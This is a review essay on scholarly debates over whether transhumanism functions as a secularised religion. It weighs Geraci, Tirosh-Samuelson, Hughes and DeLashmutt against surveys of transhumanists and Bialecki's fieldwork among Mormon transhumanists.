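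Geraci also writes that belief in uploading and in transcendent machines is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His best evidence is a contrast with Japan. Followers of Shinto find *kami*, or spiritual power, in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When factories brought in early industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In Geraci's account, the Japanese welcome robots into public life without needing an apocalyptic story. If work on robots were enough to make people dream of leaving their bodies, one would expect that dream to be equally prominent in Japan.

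This is the right kind of test, but one country is not enough, because Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion. Geraci calls research on the subject tentative and says scholars have no idea how Indian traditions might affect robotics. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, so his explanation works only in hindsight, and such explanations are easy to find.

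### The symposium of December 2012

Geraci also contributed an article on video games to the 2012 symposium, and Cole-Turner contributed his comparison of the singularity with the Rapture. The other two articles, by Hava Tirosh-Samuelson and James Hughes, deal with transhumanism as a whole.

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), Tirosh-Samuelson, a professor of Jewish studies at Arizona State University, separates two strands of transhumanism. She describes the strand that seeks to enhance people in the present as "straightforwardly secular", a continuation of nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. She describes the strand that looks forward to immortality in machines as "saturated with religious themes".

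She writes, "By all measures, then, transhumanism functions as a religion", though one would expect her to conclude that only the second strand is a secularized religion. Her evidence is that the movement has authoritative texts, leaders, values and a story about where history is going, but a political party has all of these too. She predicts that transhumanists will eventually develop rituals, which suggests that they had few or none in 2012. She also remarks that, unlike Mormons, they have yet to turn their ideology into social action or education. Rituals and shared work are what one would look for in a belief that organises people's lives, so her own observations count against her conclusion.

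Tirosh-Samuelson's argument is stronger when she traces transhumanism's historical descent from religion. The biologist Julian Huxley published a book called *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, and in 1957 he proposed the name "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. He rejected the supernatural but spoke freely of destiny and the sacred. Tirosh-Samuelson also discusses Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted humanity to unite in raising the dead by scientific means. Fedorov inspired leading scientists of the Russian space programme, and the Russian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2003, adopted his view. Historians can check this line of influence from a Christian doctrine of resurrection to a transhumanist organisation. It does not obviously extend to Kurzweil, who, she admits, may not have known Fedorov's theology in any detail.

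Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, belongs to the left wing of the transhumanist movement. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he describes transhumanism as a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations". He begins with Gilgamesh's search for immortality, the promises of resurrection in Isaiah and Paul, and a Buddhist prophecy of a righteous kingdom whose people live for 80,000 years. He argues that Enlightenment thinkers kept these aspirations and looked to science and reason to fulfil them. The Marquis de Condorcet expected people to conquer disease and death, and Denis Diderot imagined taking brains apart and later putting them back together.

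Hughes accepts that the idea of progress is a secular version of Christian eschatology, and says this thesis is not new. But his wider history makes Christianity less important as a source. If people longed for endless life in ancient Mesopotamia and Buddhist Asia, Kurzweil could have the same longing without getting it from the Bible. The Buddhist prophecy of a perfect age to come also complicates Geraci's contrast with Japan. If Geraci is right about Japanese robotics, having such a prophecy is not enough to make people want to upload themselves.

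Hughes reports that most Singularitarians, the transhumanists who expect the singularity soon, angrily reject any comparison with the Rapture. He quotes a Wikipedia list of differences between the two, which he presumes a Singularitarian wrote. According to the list, human beings will cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain, insiders get no privileges, unbelievers are not punished, and the belief rests on evidence. Hughes undermines several of these points. Kurzweil claims that his trends have continued through wars and depressions, which implies that human choices have little effect on them. Moravec warns that an entity that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", which Hughes interprets as "Tribulations and damnation for the late adopters". These parallels do not refute the appeal to evidence, however, because a resemblance between the two stories cannot show that Kurzweil's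 data are wrong.

Hughes has his own reasons to like the idea that transhumanism has religious ancestry, so his account is not necessarily a reluctant admission. Tirosh-Samuelson notes that Hughes has urged transhumanists to seek allies among religious believers.

### What would follow if the thesis were true

People who fear death may arrive at similar hopes without borrowing from one another, so even a long list of parallels does not prove that transhumanism descends from religion. The best reply is to trace the steps of that descent, as Tirosh-Samuelson does with Fedorov. The philosopher Francis Bacon is a more important case. O'Donnell (2016), in *Secularizing Demons*, explains that Bacon thought humanity had lost both its innocence and its dominion over nature at the Fall. Faith might repair the first loss, and the arts and sciences could partly repair the second. Hughes begins his modern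 history with Bacon's utopia *New Atlantis* (1626), whose scientists work on prolonging life. Bacon therefore had a Christian reason for wanting science to improve the human condition. But vaccines and refrigerators can be traced to the same source, so we learn little from this about uploading in particular.

In his doctoral thesis, *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) calls the movement "a survival of Christian religious ideology" in secular form. He follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularised concept remains religious. By the same reasoning, Sherbert links democracy, tolerance and freedom to Christian history. He may be right, but his argument would then make transhumanism religious only in the sense that democracy is.

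Broad definitions cause the same trouble for the claim that transhumanism functions as a religion. DeLashmutt relies on Tillich's idea of religion as ultimate concern. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human "with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman", which seems to cover much science fiction and some animal-rights campaigning. Szerszynski had already cited the religion scholar William Arnal's point that definitions by cultural function apply equally well to things nobody would call religions.

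Tillich's definition can be defended, though. It applies only to a person who has one concern that overrides all the others, so it does not make everyone who takes vitamins religious. What a person would sacrifice for a concern is some evidence of whether it overrides the others. The definition makes the conclusion easy to reach, but it still requires that kind of evidence.

Suzanne van Geuns, a religion scholar at the University of Wisconsin, defends the label differently in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay on the manifestos of Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei. She objects to the philosopher Emile Torres's use of "secular religion" as an accusation. She calls the phrase "not a gotcha but a guidepost" because it directs scholars to places where people expect a better age to replace the present one. Her historical example is Francis Galton,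 who hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton said outright that he wanted his science to do the work of religion, so scholars don't have to infer it from a definition. Van Geuns's use of the label is harmless and probably helpful, but it identifies a subject for research rather than a finding.

A forecast with a religious origin can still be true. Geraci recognizes this and says the theology in these books deserves attention whether or not their predictions are accurate. He also describes a special report on the singularity that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published in 2008. Most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Given what AI systems can do in 2026, that estimate looks less accurate than Kurzweil's apocalyptic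 one, at least for intellectual work.

The best reply is that a belief's origins can still affect how much trust a forecaster deserves. If Kurzweil would have expected the singularity whatever the evidence, because the story is old and comforting, then his certainty should not persuade anyone else. But this isn't a reason to ignore his graphs, which other people can check.

DeLashmutt's argument doesn't require transhumanism to be descended from Christianity, since a person could make an idol of a computer in a country where nobody had heard of Christ. Descent matters more to Cole-Turner, who argues from it that Christians cannot object in principle to going beyond the human. DeLashmutt needs some resemblance, to show that Kurzweil and Paul are answering the same question, but above all he has to show that transhumanist writers give technology the place in their lives that Christians give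 to God. Their books are reasonable evidence for that, because the claim is about the people who wrote them. But in the December article he writes about "our" protestations of secularity, which extends the claim to a whole culture, and he has far too little evidence for that.

### Who has taken up DeLashmutt's argument

DeLashmutt cites the June article in *The Technological Imaginary* to support his remarks on technological salvation. Szerszynski's reply cites only the December article. Geraci's 2010 article, which covers many of the same topics in the same journal, cites two works by Herzfeld but none by DeLashmutt. Tirosh-Samuelson names Cole-Turner, Herzfeld, Peters and Waters as Christian critics of transhumanism but does not include DeLashmutt. Hughes cites Geraci but not DeLashmutt.

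Tirosh-Samuelson's article has also been cited more often. One index lists 55 citations for it and 7 for DeLashmutt's June article. Arizona State University's record of Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a secularist faith* listed 59 in November 2025, based on the database Scopus. The gap is striking because DeLashmutt's article appeared six years earlier. But citation counts measure attention, and they include authors who object or who only want a reference for a definition. Tirosh-Samuelson wrote a broad survey with a quotable thesis in its title, which scholars in many fields can use, while DeLashmutt wrote a theological critique of three authors. Counts also depend on what an index covers, and many indexes cover books poorly, which matters in theology.

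The citation counts show that later scholars did not build much on DeLashmutt, but not that he was wrong. The lack of contact even slightly supports his claim that transhumanism resembles religion. Geraci also found hopes of salvation and resurrection in Moravec and Kurzweil, although he read them with different questions and, as far as his references show, without drawing on DeLashmutt.

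## Studies of what transhumanists believe

DeLashmutt's evidence comes from books by three authors, but most transhumanists have written no books. Researchers have to question the others or spend time with them, as a few have done, to learn what they hope for and what they would give up to get it.

### Surveys

Good figures on what transhumanists believe are scarce and old. In July 2012, Hank Pellissier of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies ran a nine-day online survey that drew 818 responses. Pellissier reports in *Transhumanists* (2012) that 81.4% of respondents were not religious, 9.5% were Christian, and 56.5% expected progress to accelerate until it reached a singularity.

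Pellissier recruited many of the survey's respondents through well-known transhumanists, who told their social media followers about it. About 90% of respondents were male, 85% were white, and more than half were under 30. A survey like this misses people outside those networks, as well as people who share transhumanist hopes but avoid the name. Terasem, the movement that paid for the survey, is one of the few groups that openly treat transhumanism as a religion.

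DeLashmutt's view is compatible with the large majority of transhumanists being unbelievers, because on Tillich's definition an atheist can have an ultimate concern. Smith (2012), a critic who regards transhumanism as a materialistic religion, cites a poll in which 71% of the institute's readers were atheists or agnostics as further evidence for his view. But if a high share of atheists supports that view, it is hard to see what poll result would count against it.

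Other answers in Pellissier's survey are more useful for testing DeLashmutt's claim that posthumanists make avoiding death their ultimate concern. Immortality was a top ambition for 72.3% of respondents, but more chose brain enhancement (85.1%) and maximising health (84.8%), and nearly as many chose ending war (68.9%). The most common reason for wanting immortality was curiosity. Respondents could apparently choose several ambitions, so these answers don't show which one overrode the rest. Their eating habits may be better evidence. Only 8% said they practised caloric restriction, which some people do in the hope of living longer. The others may have doubted that it works, but this is still far from the total surrender that Tillich describes.

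The World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies. Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that 62% of respondents were secular and 24% were religious or spiritual, including 4% who were Protestant and 2% who were Catholic. These figures are now dated, but Villegas (2023) still relies on them in *The Desire to Upload*, a theological dissertation. In the same surveys, 78% said they would consider uploading their minds. The question made uploading the only way to go on as a conscious person, so their answers don't establish that they shared Moravec's view of it.

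On a question close to DeLashmutt's own contrast, 93% of the members who answered said they expected progress to come from "human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace, or redemption". If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of the sample were religious or spiritual and still agreed. Some of them may have thought that God has no part in progress. Others may have shared Cole-Turner's view that God works through created things, but had no way to say so in their answer.

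Reynolds (2008) notes in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the association's next survey expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Geraci's apocalyptic pattern therefore seems to have fitted a large minority of members at the time.

Hughes also describes a pilot survey by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge of 430 people, only about a hundred of whom were transhumanists. A third of the atheists and agnostics supported mind uploading, compared with 10–20% of firm believers in God. This gap is roughly what one would expect if uploading were a substitute for heaven. But most of the unbelievers did not support it either, and believers may have had other reasons to object, such as their ideas about the soul.

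### Bialecki among the Mormon transhumanists

Jon Bialecki, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, began studying the Mormon Transhumanist Association in the spring of 2015. He used participant observation, taking part in the group's activities while studying it. By 2020 he had conducted well over a hundred hours of interviews and attended four of the association's annual conferences.

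In a 2016 talk, *Doubt, hope, and speculation*, Bialecki told members of the association why this method matters. A doctoral student in American studies had recently used the association as an example in an essay on the patriarchal logic of transhumanism. Bialecki pointed out that several women sat on its board and that many members sympathised with the campaign to ordain women. He thought that scholars who work mainly from texts tend to look for the essence of a movement and miss such differences within it, a warning that also applies to DeLashmutt.

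Fourteen people, mostly graduates of Brigham Young University who worked in Utah's technology industry, founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. It had more than a thousand members by 2020. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and does not speak for it. Other religious transhumanists have organised too. Unitarian Universalists did so in 2004, and the Christian Transhumanist Association formed more recently.

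A 2010 survey of the Mormon Transhumanist Association's members found that 77% identified as theists and the same share belonged to the Church (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). The association's later figures should be read with caution because only 66 of its 481 members took part in the 2014 survey (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2015).

Bialecki met devout members, doubters and people who had left the Church. *Mormon Transhumanists*, a review of his book in the journal *Dialogue*, highlights his finding that some had joined for reasons unrelated to technology. The Church's history and its policies on race, sex and gender troubled them, and the association gave them another way to be Mormon. The publisher's summary of *Machines for Making Gods* (Bialecki 2022) adds that the association's ideas relieved some of the social pressure that comes with losing one's faith in much of the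 Mormon West. Transhumanism therefore made it easier for these members to stay in a religion, whereas DeLashmutt describes technology as taking religion's place.

The founders came to suspect that God meant people to fulfil some of his promises through engineering. Mormon teaching makes this easier to believe than most Christian theology does, because it holds that God has a material body and that people can become like him. Mormons also baptise living people on behalf of the dead, and the Church keeps an enormous genealogical archive for this. Bialecki (2025), in *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*, describes members who speculate about using such records to simulate their ancestors. They generally regard the simulated ancestor as the real person brought back to life. Menacho and Puig-Puig's complaint that transhumanists offer nothing to people who have already died therefore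 does not apply to these members.

These believers see no need to choose between God and technology. DeLashmutt could reply that their hope is still immanent, because a God with a body and a location is part of the finite world and so fails Tillich's test. That reply is consistent, but it is an objection to Mormon doctrine and has little to do with computers. The Protestants and Catholics in the general surveys are a harder case for him, because they may believe in the same God he does. The published results don't show how they combine hope in God with hope in technology.

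### Is secular transhumanism a different thing?

Bialecki also uses the Mormons to test a theory by another anthropologist, Abou Farman. Farman argues that secular societies ended religion's monopoly on questions about the fate of the person, the species and the universe. People could now look to science for answers too, but those answers were bleak: consciousness stops at death, humanity will probably die out, and the universe will run down. Transhumanists look for a better fate within science, which they can do because they think everything, including a person, consists of information. Farman's argument resembles Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation.

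Bialecki reasons that if Farman is right, transhumanism should look different when people add a religion to it, and he finds that it does. Mormon transhumanists hope to raise all the dead, while few secular transhumanists show much interest in raising anyone. Kurzweil is a partial exception, since he has collected his late father's writings and music to recreate him as an AI. Mormon transhumanists also care about physical matter. Several told Bialecki that a body rebuilt after freezing should include material from the old one, even if this weren't technically necessary.

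Bialecki concludes that secular transhumanism is not simply religion in disguise. The differences he finds are real, but they show only that secular transhumanism is unlike Mormonism. A Mormon and a Baptist also disagree about raising the dead and about what a spirit is made of, and nobody infers that one of them has no religion. Bialecki partly concedes this when he limits his result to what happens when "this religion" enters the picture.

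Bialecki's survey of other anthropologists' work shows mixed results. Anya Bernstein found that some Russian transhumanists embrace religion, others admit its influence without calling themselves religious, and still others reject it, which suggests that transhumanists' relationship to religion varies even within one country. Annelin Eriksen thinks transhumanism clearly draws on Christian themes. Jennifer Huberman asks whether it is a "revitalization movement", in which charismatic figures renew a society in decline, but considers it too early to say.

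### William James and the machines

In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, another *Zygon* article, published in March 2026, Horváth and Lovász complain that scholars on both sides have neglected what transhumanists experience. They name Tirosh-Samuelson on one side, who calls transhumanism a secular faith, and Boris Rähme on the other, who calls it a secular ideology because most of it contains nothing supernatural.

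Horváth and Lovász take their definition of religion from the philosopher William James. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James defined religion as what individuals feel and do in relation to whatever they consider divine. He identified four marks of mystical experiences: they are hard to put into words, they seem to reveal some truth, they do not last long, and the person feels in the grip of a higher power. James judged such experiences by their effects on a person's life, not their causes. Horváth and Lovász infer that an experience produced by virtual reality, a brain implant or a drug might be as valid as one that comes in prayer.

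Their complaint is fair, but their article does little to remedy the neglect. They did no interviews or surveys of their own, and both of their first-person reports come from Mormon transhumanists in Bialecki's book. In one, Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the association, looks forward to meeting the dead again, which is a hope rather than an experience. In the other, which is more relevant, a woman who had complications in childbirth remembers the hospital equipment with gratitude and says, "The machines brought me life."

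Horváth and Lovász find "all the hallmarks" of James's religious experience in such reports. The woman was certainly passive, and the emergency did not last. It is less clear that she learned a hidden truth or that words failed her, since she describes the event rather well. Because she already belonged to a religious group, her story cannot show what secular transhumanists feel. Horváth and Lovász's secular example is Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which a fictional posthuman struggles to describe a bliss beyond human language, so it does not report an experience anyone actually had.

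Horváth and Lovász call the religiosity they describe "technognostic". *Gnosis* is Greek for knowledge, and they use it to mean access to something previously hidden. A technognostic person combines confidence in human technology with a religiously motivated hope for transcendence. The word appears only in their abstract, and they don't explain how to recognise such a person. The description suits Mormon transhumanists well enough. Extending it to the rest of the movement risks a mistake they criticise in others. They say accounts in the style of Eric Voegelin, who called modern utopian politics "gnosticism", erase the differences between movements.

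They conclude cautiously that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it gives people religious experiences, and they ask other scholars to find out how often it does. If secular transhumanists have such experiences, DeLashmutt's case would be somewhat stronger, because a person who feels saved by a machine may be close to revering it. But an experience that passes in an hour is not yet an ultimate concern. James, for example, did not devote his life to nitrous oxide, although he thought that inhaling it had taught him something important about consciousness.

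### Why transhumanists say it is not a religion

Secular transhumanists often deny that transhumanism is a religion, and many are hostile to religion. Bialecki reports that they commonly see religion as a competitor that makes fraudulent promises of eternal life. They call religious people "deathists" because they think belief in an afterlife leads people to accept death when they should be fighting it. Many also fear that believers will try to ban the technologies transhumanists are counting on. Humanity+ once expelled the Mormon association, allegedly for being religious, and readmitted it only after a change of leadership.

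This hostility gives DeLashmutt some support, because people who call religion a competitor seem to accept that religion and transhumanism both offer an answer to death. But competing with religion does not make transhumanism a religion, just as medicine does not become a religion when a doctor and a faith healer compete for the same patients.

According to Villegas, the philosopher Max More thinks that progress and evolution never end, so transhumanism has no final goal, and he rejects Teilhard's belief that everything will converge on God. If so, More has no eschatology in the usual sense, but Villegas replies that digital immortality is an endpoint for transhumanists. Even if More is right, he has answered only part of DeLashmutt's charge, because endless improvement could itself be someone's ultimate concern, as it may be for Kurzweil.

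Bialecki sees "a purposefully cruel irony" in telling people who reject religion that they are religious without knowing it. That is a good reason for tact, but it doesn't show that the scholars who say so are mistaken. People's denials should settle whether they pray or believe in God, but people are less reliable about what matters most to them, because few find out until they have to choose. A denial therefore doesn't refute DeLashmutt's charge, but he needs more evidence than a book's tone to reject the denial.

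Spending would be better evidence of what transhumanists believe. Someone who arranges to be frozen after death has at least paid for the hope of being revived. Bialecki found that many Mormon transhumanists intend to do this and that several have bought "family plans", but they already belonged to a religion that teaches resurrection.
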